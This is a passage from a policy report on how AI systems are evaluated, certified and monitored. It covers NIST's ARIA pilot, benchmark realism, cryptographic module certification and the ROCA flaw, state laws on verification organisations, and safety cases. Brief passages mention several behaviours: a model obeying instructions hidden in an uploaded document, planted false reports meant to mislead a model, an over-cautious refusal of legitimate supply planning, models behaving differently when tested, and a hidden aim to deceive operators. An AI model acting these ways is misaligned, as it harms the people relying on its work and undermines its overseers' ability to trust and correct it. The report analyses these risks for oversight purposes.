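Kaur also measured how much two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble real use. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first comparison used the texts' distinctive words, and the second used a neural network that places sentences of similar meaning close together.

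The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries by the first method, and 0.19 and 0.055 by the second. By either method, they were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. On other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Passing both does not show that a model will perform well in ordinary use.

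The gap is unsurprising, since benchmark designers set out to write harmful requests and most people ask for other things. Kaur warns that the queries represent ordinary use and provide no evidence about deliberate attacks. An adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. To find out whether it does, researchers would need a large public collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of none and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

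Similar wording is also only a rough guide to similar behaviour. "Send me my file" and "Send me her file" differ by one word but call for opposite answers.

### The same model in a benefits agency and a supply unit

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to summarise case files. In the agency's tests, the model misreports 2 percent of records. A caseworker reads each summary with the file open, and a claimant can appeal against a wrong decision. A military unit wants to use the same model to draft its weekly supply plans. The model would read stock records, vehicle lists and road reports, then propose who gets fuel, water and spare parts.

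Each plan draws on 40 records. If the model misreports each record independently at the same rate of 2 percent, about 55 percent of the plans will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Combining more records in a document makes at least one error more likely, even when the error rate per record stays the same.

The errors also have different consequences. A wrong summary may delay one household's rent, while a wrong plan may leave a whole position without water before anyone can appeal. A planner who is short of time may not check 40 records. Some claimants lie on forms, but a hostile state can plant false road reports and keep adjusting them until they mislead the model. A model trained to be careful about weapons might also refuse to plan an ammunition delivery, which would be a failure here even if the same caution had scored well elsewhere.

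The unit can sort the agency's evidence like this:

| Evidence from the benefits agency | Use in the supply unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model version | Transfers | The unit can confirm that it has the same file |
| An ability the model has shown, such as reading a 200-page document | Transfers | The model can do it, though perhaps less often with other documents |
| A fault that testers reproduced | Transfers as a warning | A new setting doesn't remove it, though new controls may contain it |
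| Error rate per record | Needs a check | Stock records have different formats, abbreviations and gaps |
| Refusal rate | Needs a check | The unit has legitimate reasons to discuss weapons |
| Grader's error rates | Needs a check | The agency measured them on benefit summaries |
| Clean alignment audit | Needs a check | A hidden fault might appear only with military text |
| Share of errors that staff catch | Gather anew | Different people work under different pressure |
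| Resistance to attack | Gather anew | The attackers have more skill, money and patience |
| Harm caused by each error | Gather anew | It depends on the operation |

Evidence that something can happen transfers better than evidence that it didn't. If the agency has seen the model obey instructions hidden in an uploaded document, the unit knows that hidden instructions can fool this version. The unit learns much less if the agency tried to fool the model and failed, because the unit's attackers may try harder.

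The checks are fairly cheap. The unit could have the model draft plans for 50 past weeks, using only the records available at the time, and compare them with what each position actually needed. If the drafts are bad, the unit can drop the idea before paying for a field exercise. Good drafts would justify the exercise but wouldn't replace it, because old records don't show how a tired planner would use the tool.

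### Three levels of testing in ARIA

NIST designed its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) to find out what happens when people use an application. ARIA tests at three levels. In model testing, evaluators send a fixed set of prompts. In red-teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for planning meals, planning travel, or discussing a television series without giving away the plot. These trivial-sounding tasks are stand-ins. Plot twists, for instance, represent private, proprietary or dangerous information. An application breaks the rules if it reveals forbidden information or withholds permitted information, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

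Results from a stand-in may not carry over to what it represents. A model might protect a medical history better than a plot twist because its developer trained it to. It might also do worse, because private details in a case file are scattered among routine ones.

The example results that NIST (2025) published show how much the level of testing can matter. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk:

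| Level of testing | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each column covers a different application and task, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The travel planner looked excellent on fixed prompts, but its risk score was three to four times as high with people. The meal planner did much worse on fixed prompts than with people. There were only eight fixed prompts for the meal planner (including a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better"), five for the travel planner and three for the television guide.

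People also found the conversations hard to judge. In the uncalibrated annotations, annotators answered 185 times that an application had broken a rule, 445 times that it hadn't, and 111 times, or about 15 percent of all answers, that they couldn't tell.

The pilot therefore supports ARIA's design more than it supports any particular score. *Branching Out* (2025), which presents the scoring method, does not rank the models because the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the programme is not designed for operations, oversight, reporting or certification. Later versions should let agencies adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The supply unit could already copy the three levels without using the scores.

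### Designing a test around the organisation

ARIA starts with tasks that NIST chose. The TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 instead starts with what an organisation wants to know. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages. For the supply unit, they might go like this:

1. *Articulate and organise.* The unit states its objective, which is that no position should run short of water or fuel because of an AI-drafted plan.
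2. *Define and construct.* It decides what to measure and builds the tests, such as the 50 past weeks and an exercise with falsified road reports.
3. *Apply and measure.* It runs the tests with its own planners.
4. *Synthesise and interrogate.* It works out what the results support, and what it still doesn't know.

In NIST's vocabulary, the assessment consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. This order is sensible because an organisation that starts by choosing a benchmark tends to measure whatever that benchmark covers.

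Marks, a consultant on technology risk, welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests. The draft warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people target it, and recommends several complementary methods, including real-world tests. Marks fears that compliance departments will turn the framework into another checklist anyway. Before relying on a result, Marks would ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected them, and what it didn't test. The housing office could ask the same questions of a vendor that sends it an impressive report.

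Because the framework lets an organisation set its own objectives, the organisation can leave out inconvenient ones. If the supply unit asked only whether the assistant saved time, it could complete all four stages properly and never find out that positions were running short. Somebody who doesn't want the purchase to go ahead should therefore review the first stage. Two units with different objectives would also struggle to compare their results.

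A third NIST document, the draft on uplift (SP 2400-801), is open for comments until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the difference an AI system makes, so a study of it needs a group with the system and a comparison group without it. Ideally, researchers assign people to the groups at random, because otherwise the most eager or skilled planners might all choose to use the system.

Suppose that new planners leave a position short in 12 percent of exercises without the assistant and in 7 percent with it, while experienced planners do so in 4 percent without it and 5 percent with it. The assistant helps new planners by five percentage points and may slightly hurt experienced ones. The assistant's own error rate would show neither effect. Uplift can therefore change when the staff change, even if the model does not, so a unit of experienced planners shouldn't rely on a figure measured at a training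 school.

The same reasoning applies to dangerous uses. A model that explains how to attack a network helps a novice more than an expert, who may already know how. A laboratory that reports uplift has to say whose ability it measured and what else those people could use, such as an internet search or a colleague.

### Testing for civilian agencies through USAi

USAi, a platform run by the General Services Administration (GSA), lets federal agencies try models before deciding what to buy. CAISI agreed in March 2026 to help with evaluation, according to Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* (2026). NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes USAi as both a secure AI platform and a central set of procurement tools.

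According to GSA, CAISI will provide tools and advice on methods, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and support hands-on testing within real federal workflows. ExecutiveGov adds that CAISI will help develop guidelines for assessing AI before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards.

If every agency uses a shared platform with the same model version, servers and filters, one team can test those parts for all of them. But the documents, the staff and the consequences of an error still differ between agencies. A test within a benefits workflow is good evidence for another benefits office, some evidence for a tax office, and very little for a team that investigates plane crashes. Agencies might also mistake a model's presence on the platform for approval of any use they plan for it.

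GSA first offered USAi free and now intends to charge for it, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. If a small agency pays by the month, it has a reason to cut its trial short.

The best test material for an agency is its own files, which it often can't give to a laboratory. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this problem (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The two will study how to test AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, for reasons such as data protection or national security. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

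A laboratory could in principle use such software to test the assistant on real claimants' letters without the letters leaving the housing office. According to guidance on benchmarks, evaluators should read transcripts, but here the laboratory's evaluators couldn't. Someone in the office with permission to see the files would have to read them, following the laboratory's instructions.

### Military law and classified tests

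The US Defense Department is bringing AI from eight vendors onto classified networks. GovWin IQ reports that the purposes include combining data and supporting decisions in complex operations. The department's common framework for assessing such models isn't due until 2027.

Congress ordered that framework in section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, a summary in a database of AI laws, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the team responsible for it. The department must assess its major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress, and the team disbands by 2030.

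AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2026 as the deadline for setting up the team and June 2027 for the framework. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it applies across the department and covers both AI development and procurement.

Other sections deal with parts of the same problem:

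- Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity policy for AI within 180 days and a report by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.
- Section 1532 bans AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from certain countries, with exceptions case by case. The ban depends on who made a model, so nobody has to test how the model behaves.
- Section 6602 requires each US intelligence agency to track the efficacy, safety and fairness of its AI, as Lawfare reports. Section 6603 calls for testing standards, based on risk, for common uses of AI.

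Congress has considered adding to these rules. The House Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 has one section on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and another on deploying models rapidly. A Senate bill, the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), would require the department to study how AI affects its personnel's skills and readiness, starting no later than 1 August 2027. Such a study would help the supply unit because a planner who has relied on the assistant for two years may no longer be able to plan without it when the network fails, which no test of the model would reveal.

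Outsiders can read these laws and check whether the department meets its deadlines, but they can check much less about the tests themselves. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and Microsoft has also committed to developing shared datasets and workflows with government scientists. If the configuration is secret, a university researcher can't tell whether the tested system matches the deployed one. When testing is classified, only people with clearances can check it, and some of them may work for the organisation that wants the system.

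The department could let outsiders check more of this without revealing an operation. It could publish the testing method and let them try it on invented supply data. It could also report the number of trials, how the testers chose them, the grader's error rates and the date of the model version. Outsiders could then judge whether the method could support the department's conclusion, but not whether the testers had followed the method. Congress would need inspectors with security clearances and no stake in the purchase to check that.

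### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring samples from real use, so it avoids the mismatch between test inputs and real ones. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the obstacles to monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Their report records what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how often each difficulty occurs.

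They divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What the supply unit might ask |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the plans still accurate? |
| Operations | Does the service stay up when many units use it? |
| Human factors | Do planners understand the drafts and check them? |
| Security | Is someone feeding it false reports? |
| Compliance | Does its use follow the law and the unit's orders? |
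| Large-scale impacts | What happens if the whole army plans this way? |

Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the literature, which may mean researchers have neglected them. These factors could well matter most for the supply unit.

The first difficulty is that the right answers for real cases are often late, expensive to obtain or unavailable. A benefits agency may learn of a wrong summary only when a claimant wins an appeal months later, and it learns nothing about claimants who never appeal. If a commander changes a supply plan before anyone uses it, the unit can't observe whether the original would have worked.

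Organisations also need a baseline and a threshold for action, and many have neither. Without these, an organisation can easily miss *drift*, a gradual change in the inputs or in performance. The benefits agency's results could become out of date when Parliament changes the rules, and the supply unit's results could become out of date when the roads freeze. A reviewer who reads 50 letters a week would expect to find one disclosure a month at a rate of 0.5 percent and four at 2 percent, so even a fourfold rise could take weeks to notice.

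Logs may also be scattered across several systems, and staff may use AI on personal devices, where the organisation can't monitor it. Workshop participants worried that logs could expose private information, and one asked how to monitor an air-gapped system, meaning one with no connection to outside networks. In the supply unit's case, the developer's engineers might never see the failures they need to fix.

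Asking users for feedback helps less than it should because people ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when they are unhappy, and planners who trust a bad draft won't complain about it.

Rao and colleagues also found no trusted common standards for monitoring, and one reason is that good measures depend on how a system is used. A participant complained that differing metrics made it hard to build monitoring into a shared platform, which USAi would need to do. USAi could still record model versions, outages and refusals for every agency, and let each agency define what counts as a bad answer.

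### What public money should pay for first

CAISSI can't afford to test every model and every setting. If a proper field trial cost $200,000 (an invented figure), the centre's annual budget of about $15 million would pay for 75 trials and nothing else, and federal agencies have far more than 75 uses for AI.

One argument for funding general model tests first is that when the centre finds a weakness in a model, every agency that uses the model can act on it. Some dangers also exist regardless of what an agency buys. The housing office would never test whether a model helps criminals attack hospitals, but such a model is dangerous even if the office doesn't buy it. Common methods can also save time. Washington Technology describes the hope that a standard way of understanding models will help agencies adopt them quickly. The advocacy group ARI argues in its account of section 1533 that military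 oversight of AI can't be ad hoc.

One reason to test AI in each setting is that it can fail after an organisation buys it. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that organisations still struggle to integrate AI, which sometimes fails to support their mission or even undermines it. Their team gathered more than 1,200 resources on the subject, so advice is available, but organisations may lack the time and staff to apply it. The supply unit couldn't have learned from a higher score on a general benchmark that 55 percent of its plans would contain an error. Developers also have commercial reasons to run general tests themselves, while only the housing office has much reason to test its own letters.

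Testing in each setting also has drawbacks. Others can reuse less of what it produces, small agencies lack people who can run the tests, and a manager who has already promised the new system to a minister may not want to find a fault. NIST's Mark Przybocki told GovCIO Media & Research that both general and context-specific evaluation are important, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on each.

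Section 6603's idea of standards for common uses suggests a compromise. Many offices, for example, want AI to summarise files for a decision-maker. A central laboratory could build a kit for that use, with sample files, a scoring rule, a grader that has been checked, and scripts for attackers. Each office would add a sample of its own cases and have its staff try the system. The kit would cost more than a single trial but could serve hundreds of offices.

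Central funding should go first to testing for dangers that no buyer would pay to find, and then to kits like this one. Agencies should budget for a trial in their particular setting as part of the purchase, as they do for staff training. An agency that can't afford the trial can still limit what the system may do, for example by letting it draft letters but not send them.

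## What a certificate could say, and who could issue it

An agency that can't afford its own trial might prefer to buy an assistant that a competent outsider has already certified. Governments run a similar certification scheme for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles the keys. That scheme is a better guide for AI than one that exists only on paper, because it has run long enough to have had at least one serious failure.

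### How a cryptographic module gets its certificate

The United States and Canada run the scheme together. Its written standard, FIPS 140-3, sets security requirements for modules. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes the route to a certificate:

1. The vendor hires an independent laboratory that holds an accreditation for this kind of work.
2. The laboratory tests the module against the standard and submits its results.
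3. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the submission.
4. If they accept it, they issue a certificate for that module.

NIST calls this validation, but the outcome is a certification of a named product.

NIST treats uncertified encryption as no protection at all, so a US agency that has to encrypt its data must use a certified module. The certificate stays on an active list for five years and then becomes "historical", which means agencies may keep the module in existing systems but shouldn't put it in new ones. A change of standard also makes certificates historical. Under the timetable in NIST (2019), all certificates issued under the older FIPS 140-2 became historical on 22 September 2026, even if the products had not changed.

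NIST's *Validated Modules* also tells buyers what a certificate leaves out. Nobody has assessed the supplier's reliability or ownership, or checked the vendor's description of the module. If the module is part of a larger product, the certificate doesn't cover the rest of that product. A buyer should ask the vendor for a signed letter naming the certificate, then compare the version number with the one in the public entry.

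### The certified chips that made weak keys

In January 2017, researchers from Masaryk University and two partner organisations discovered a flaw, later known as ROCA, in Infineon chips. The chips generated RSA keys, which people use to sign documents and encrypt messages. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, but finding the primes from it should be practically impossible.

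Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith’s Attack*, showed that Infineon's software built every prime to the same pattern:

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is a known number, the product of the first few dozen or few hundred primes, so only k and a are secret. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but contains only 99 bits of secret information. An attacker who had someone's public key could use the pattern to recover the primes and then forge that person's signature. *Public disclosure*, from Masaryk's CRoCS laboratory, put the worst-case price of renting enough computing to do this at $76 for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit one.

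The software, which dated from 2012 or earlier, was in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and, at a high assurance level, under Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products. Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected, including some used in identity cards and passports.

The flaw may have survived certification partly because Infineon supplied the library without its source code, even to the certifiers. The FIPS 140-2 standard may also have encouraged the flawed design, because it set conditions on the numbers next to each prime, which gave designers a reason to construct primes instead of drawing them at random. Nemec and colleagues think speed was the likelier motive. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* calls the algorithm "Fast Prime", which fits that explanation.

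The researchers had no source code either. They found the flaw by studying the statistics of a large number of keys exported from the cards. Once they knew the pattern, they could check a key in microseconds, with no false alarms in a million tests. The missing test would have taken almost no time, but the certifiers hadn't known to run it. Ansper (2017) summarized the lesson as "Certified is not Secure" on a slide for an Estonian audience.

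In an earlier case, Bernstein et al. factored 184 keys from government-issued smart cards whose manufacturer advertised their certifications. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review by a former evaluator, describes a certified PIN-entry device that someone defeated with a small hole and a paperclip. Certification can still be useful. *sec-certs* (2023), an automated analysis of Common Criteria certificates, found that products meeting certain security requirements had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is only a correlation, since careful vendors may choose those requirements, but it suggests that the content of a standard matters.

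### What AI testing lacks

AI testing lacks nearly everything that makes the cryptographic scheme work:

| Part of the scheme | Cryptographic modules | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A written standard that laboratories can test against | No agreed standard for safe behaviour |
| Right answers | An algorithm's output is correct or it isn't | Often depend on context and on the grader |
| Testers | Accredited laboratories, with a competency exam for testers | No accreditation specific to AI evaluators |
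| Review | Two governments check each laboratory's submission | No equivalent check |
| Public register | Certificates marked active, historical or revoked | None |
| Reason to take part | Agencies can't rely on uncertified encryption | Mostly goodwill and reputation |

Governments could create a register or a purchasing rule within a year or two, but right answers are harder to supply. Patel points out that a device either computes a named encryption algorithm or doesn't, which leaves no room for argument. But whether a letter to a landlord reveals too much about a tenant is a matter of judgment.

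Even in conventional security testing, laboratories find it hard to prove that a product refused something for the right reason. In Patel's example, an evaluator types a wrong password into an encrypted connection and the device closes it. The recording shows that the connection closed, but the encryption hides why. When the housing assistant refuses a stranger's request, it may do so because the stranger has no right to the file, because the request contains the word "records", or because the request looks like a test. The transcript can look the same in each case.

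### Four things a certificate could be about

A vendor that advertises its AI as "certified" could mean any of four things, and only some of them are available:

| Object of the certificate | What it might say | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's management process | "The vendor assesses and reviews AI risks as ISO/IEC 42001 requires." | Yes |
| The evaluator's competence | "This laboratory can competently test language models for disclosure of personal data." | General laboratory accreditation exists, but nothing specific to AI evaluators |
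| A measured result | "Version 4.2 disclosed a record in 12 of these 500 requests." | As a test report, without a recognised certification scheme behind it |
| Safe behaviour in use | "The assistant is safe for benefit offices." | No |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how the organisation assesses risks, and how it reviews its work and corrects mistakes. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against it. A vendor could hold the certificate and still sell an assistant that leaks records, if it had identified the risk, judged it acceptable and documented the decision. The certificate is still useful to the housing office because it gives some evidence about whether the company will deal with later faults, which a test of the current version can't provide.

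Kalkar and colleagues report that the criteria and institutions needed to accredit evaluators don't exist yet. They suggest adopting the proficiency tests used in forensic science, in which examiners analyse cases whose answers the organiser already knows. Where possible, the organiser would slip these cases into routine work, since people may also be more careful when they know they are being tested.

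A certificate for a measured result would be the closest to those issued for cryptographic modules. The laboratory would name the version, the test and the outcome, and a second body would review the work. A certificate of safe behaviour in use would have to cover a particular office with its own tools, staff and letters, because results depend on the configuration, and no existing scheme attempts this.

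### Laws on independent verification organisations

Several American states want private bodies to do the evaluating. An *independent verification organisation*, or IVO, is a licensed group of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets stated criteria for safety or trustworthiness. The table gives the position in October 2026, as Kalkar and colleagues recorded it:

| Measure | Status | Duty on AI companies | Who approves the evaluators |
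|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | None | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | None; pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly audit of large frontier developers from 2028 | Nobody named |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | None; orders a study of IVOs | Not applicable |
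| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | None | Attorney General |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits of frontier models every six months | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Assessment of very large developers every six months | Commerce Department |

California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator McNerney's office, but there may not be any IVOs by then. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, approval criteria and suspension procedures for IVOs. No company has to hire an IVO, and the state must publish a notice that it isn't endorsing any AI system. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

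An earlier draft would have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and a set of advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has no such commission, and the agency must instead identify and consider standards that others have written, few of which are ready for the purpose. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with registration due by 2029, CIO Dive reports.

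Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors, whereas hiring one of California's approved evaluators will be voluntary. The Illinois auditors won't need approval, but they must be competent and financially independent of the developer. The Illinois law covers only catastrophic risks, so an audit under it wouldn't help the housing office. Connecticut encourages companies to volunteer for verification by letting them use it as evidence in a civil case.

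The June federal draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and would override some state AI laws. Protection from lawsuits might attract more evaluators, but it would remove one of the few penalties for careless work.

Schwab and colleagues reviewed twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Almost all the evaluation bodies they identified lacked the power to act on their own findings.

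### The auditors due by New Year

In early December 2026, six companies agreed with the White House on dates for carrying out the voluntary AI accord they had signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX and lists what each has promised.

By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, one purpose of the controls is to make sure "models do not access digital or technical systems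 in unexpected ways".

The companies can therefore hire their auditors a month before the internal standards for the controls are due. The auditors have no deadline to finish. The requirement to "monitor model safety" is also too vague to certify against. So far the companies have only promised to hire auditors, but this could still be a useful start if the auditors get real access and publish what they find.

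Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings soon followed. An evaluator who works inside a company may learn far more than one who receives a model for two weeks, but will also find it harder to quarrel with the company.

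### Who pays

The company under evaluation usually chooses its evaluator and often pays them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before 2008. A bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could try another, so agencies had a reason to be generous, and investors relied on ratings that understated the risk.

California's law lets an IVO accept market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This bars a company from paying only if it passes, but the IVO still has an incentive to be lenient, because one that fails its first three clients may not get a fourth.

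Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for finishing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. IVOs also couldn't sell advice on fixing the faults they discover. Similar fees already exist in the US, where public companies fund the board that oversees their auditors and drug companies have paid towards the regulator's reviews since 1992. A voluntary fund is weaker. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, but the board still relies on Meta to top it up.

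A compulsory fund needs legislation, and its administrator may choose evaluators badly or slowly. The cryptographic scheme has a simpler safeguard. Vendors choose their own laboratory, but government reviewers check its submission before issuing a certificate, and according to NIST's *Modules In Process List* the laboratory must pay NIST a fee before the review starts. A lenient laboratory therefore has to convince an official who doesn't depend on the vendor for work. But national schemes also review Common Criteria evaluations, and critics cited by Patel still blame weak certificates on vendors choosing and paying the laboratory. Reviewers have fewer firm rules to apply to AI, so taking the choice of laboratory away from the company seems worth the extra trouble.

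### Who accredits the evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues want the body that approves IVOs not to do evaluations itself. Under the federal draft, CAISI would license IVOs while also testing models. If CAISI and an IVO reached different results on the same model, CAISI would be judging a licensee that had contradicted it. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar objection to the NSA's double role under Order 14409.

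The approving body needn't be part of government. ABET, a non-profit organisation, accredits American engineering degrees through expert peer review, with published criteria and an appeals procedure. A private body could be safer from a change of administration, but it might be easier for the industry it oversees to capture.

Whoever does the job will have little to check at first, because few evaluation methods have been validated. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose checking expertise, conflicts of interest and record-keeping first, and requiring validated methods as they appear. Approval would cover a defined kind of work, so a group approved to assess classroom tutors would need separate approval to assess cyber capabilities. Inspectors would also reopen some finished evaluations, including some chosen at random.

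This is probably the only practical order, but it means that for the first few years an approved IVO might be honest and capable yet use a test that nobody has shown to work. The IVO should admit this beside the result, where a buyer will see it.

### What a finding covers

In Common Criteria, the vendor writes the document that defines which parts of the product the laboratory will examine. According to Patel, a vendor that draws this boundary too widely has to produce evidence about components it doesn't control, while one that draws it too narrowly may get a true certificate that excludes the features customers use most. The vendor can also assume that something outside the product will perform a security function, such as the customer's own directory checking passwords, and the laboratory then never tests that function.

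The housing assistant's vendor could likewise ask for a certificate that covers the model and its instructions but excludes the file search as part of the office's own systems. Information about the tenant's psychiatric treatment reached the landlord through that search, so the certificate would be accurate but would not cover the leak.

Kalkar and colleagues would have the IVO write a plan before testing, stating the question, the version, the intended use and the evidence it needs. The oversight body would judge whether the access the IVO requests is reasonable. The final record would list what the IVO tested and what it left out. The IVO could also conclude that it had too little evidence to decide, so a company couldn't improve its result by withholding documents.

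That last rule matters to public bodies that depend on a supplier. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data from its algorithmic system and failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely information, which impeded later audits. A housing office would be in a similar position if its vendor held all the logs.

### When a finding lapses

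Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Common Criteria evaluations take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If AI certification took as long, a certificate would usually describe a model that the vendor had already replaced.

The cryptographic scheme already has this problem. NIST explains that a security patch can change a module enough to invalidate its certified configuration. Agencies then have to choose between installing the patch promptly and keeping a certified product. NIST is trying to automate more of the process because validation timelines are, according to its project overview, "often incompatible" with industry's release cycles.

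If every change cancelled an AI certificate, vendors would have a reason to delay fixes. But if small changes were exempt, a vendor could keep the certificate while altering the assistant's behaviour with one new line in its instructions. A workable compromise would be to rerun an agreed set of tests after each update and suspend the certificate if the results worsened by more than a stated margin.

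Reruns would catch only large changes, since 500 requests will usually produce no disclosures if the rate is one in 10,000. The certificate therefore also needs an expiry date, after which the laboratory repeats the full work.

A finding can also expire when the product hasn't changed. Infineon's chips were no weaker in October 2017, when the researchers published their warning, than they had been a year earlier, but attackers knew more about them. An AI certificate should also lapse if researchers find a new attack that works on the certified version or show that the test behind the certificate was faulty. Somebody needs funding to watch for such news and keep the public register up to date.

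### Safety cases

A pass mark applies the same threshold to every product, whereas a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for hazardous installations such as offshore oil platforms. The developer or operator writes the argument, and a reviewer looks for flaws in it.

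For the housing assistant, the main claim might be that the office will send out fewer than one letter a month that wrongly discloses private information. Suppose the office sends 2,000 letters a month. The argument could run as follows, with invented figures:

1. The assistant can open only the file that the caseworker has open. In 1,000 attempts to make it open another file, the access controls blocked every one.
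2. It rarely puts unnecessary private details from that file into a draft. In a trial, it did so in 2 of 1,000 letters.
3. Caseworkers catch most of these mistakes. When the office planted 50 bad letters among the ordinary ones, they caught 40 and missed 10.

The expected number of bad letters sent each month is then 2,000 × 0.002 × 0.2, or 0.8, which is just under the limit.

This is more useful to the office than a score of 99.8 percent, because it takes account of the access controls and the staff. The office could accept a weaker model if it had better controls. It can also use the argument to decide what to monitor after launch. If caseworkers start to catch only half of the planted letters, the expected figure rises to two a month and the argument no longer holds.

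The reviewer should first question the small samples. The 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 0.7 percent for 2 failures in 1,000, and to about 34 percent for 10 misses in 50. If both rates were at the upper ends of their intervals, the office would send nearly five bad letters a month. The planted letters may also have been easier to spot than real ones. If caseworkers miss 60 percent of the assistant's real mistakes, the office would send 2.4 bad letters a month at the observed failure rate.

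The main weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. The author also chooses which hazards to list, and doesn't have to provide evidence about any that are left out. The argument above covers only disclosure in letters, so it would look just as convincing if the assistant were talking claimants out of their appeals. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was badly flawed, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

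For the most capable models, a safety case may also need a claim such as "the model has no hidden aim to deceive its operators". The developer could cite a clean alignment audit, but that evidence depends on a reliable audit tool, and nobody has validated one for natural faults. The developer could instead argue that the model couldn't do much harm even with such an aim, because it has no internet access and people approve its actions. That argument is easier to test, but it no longer holds once a customer connects the model to the internet.

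### Certify, publish or demand proof

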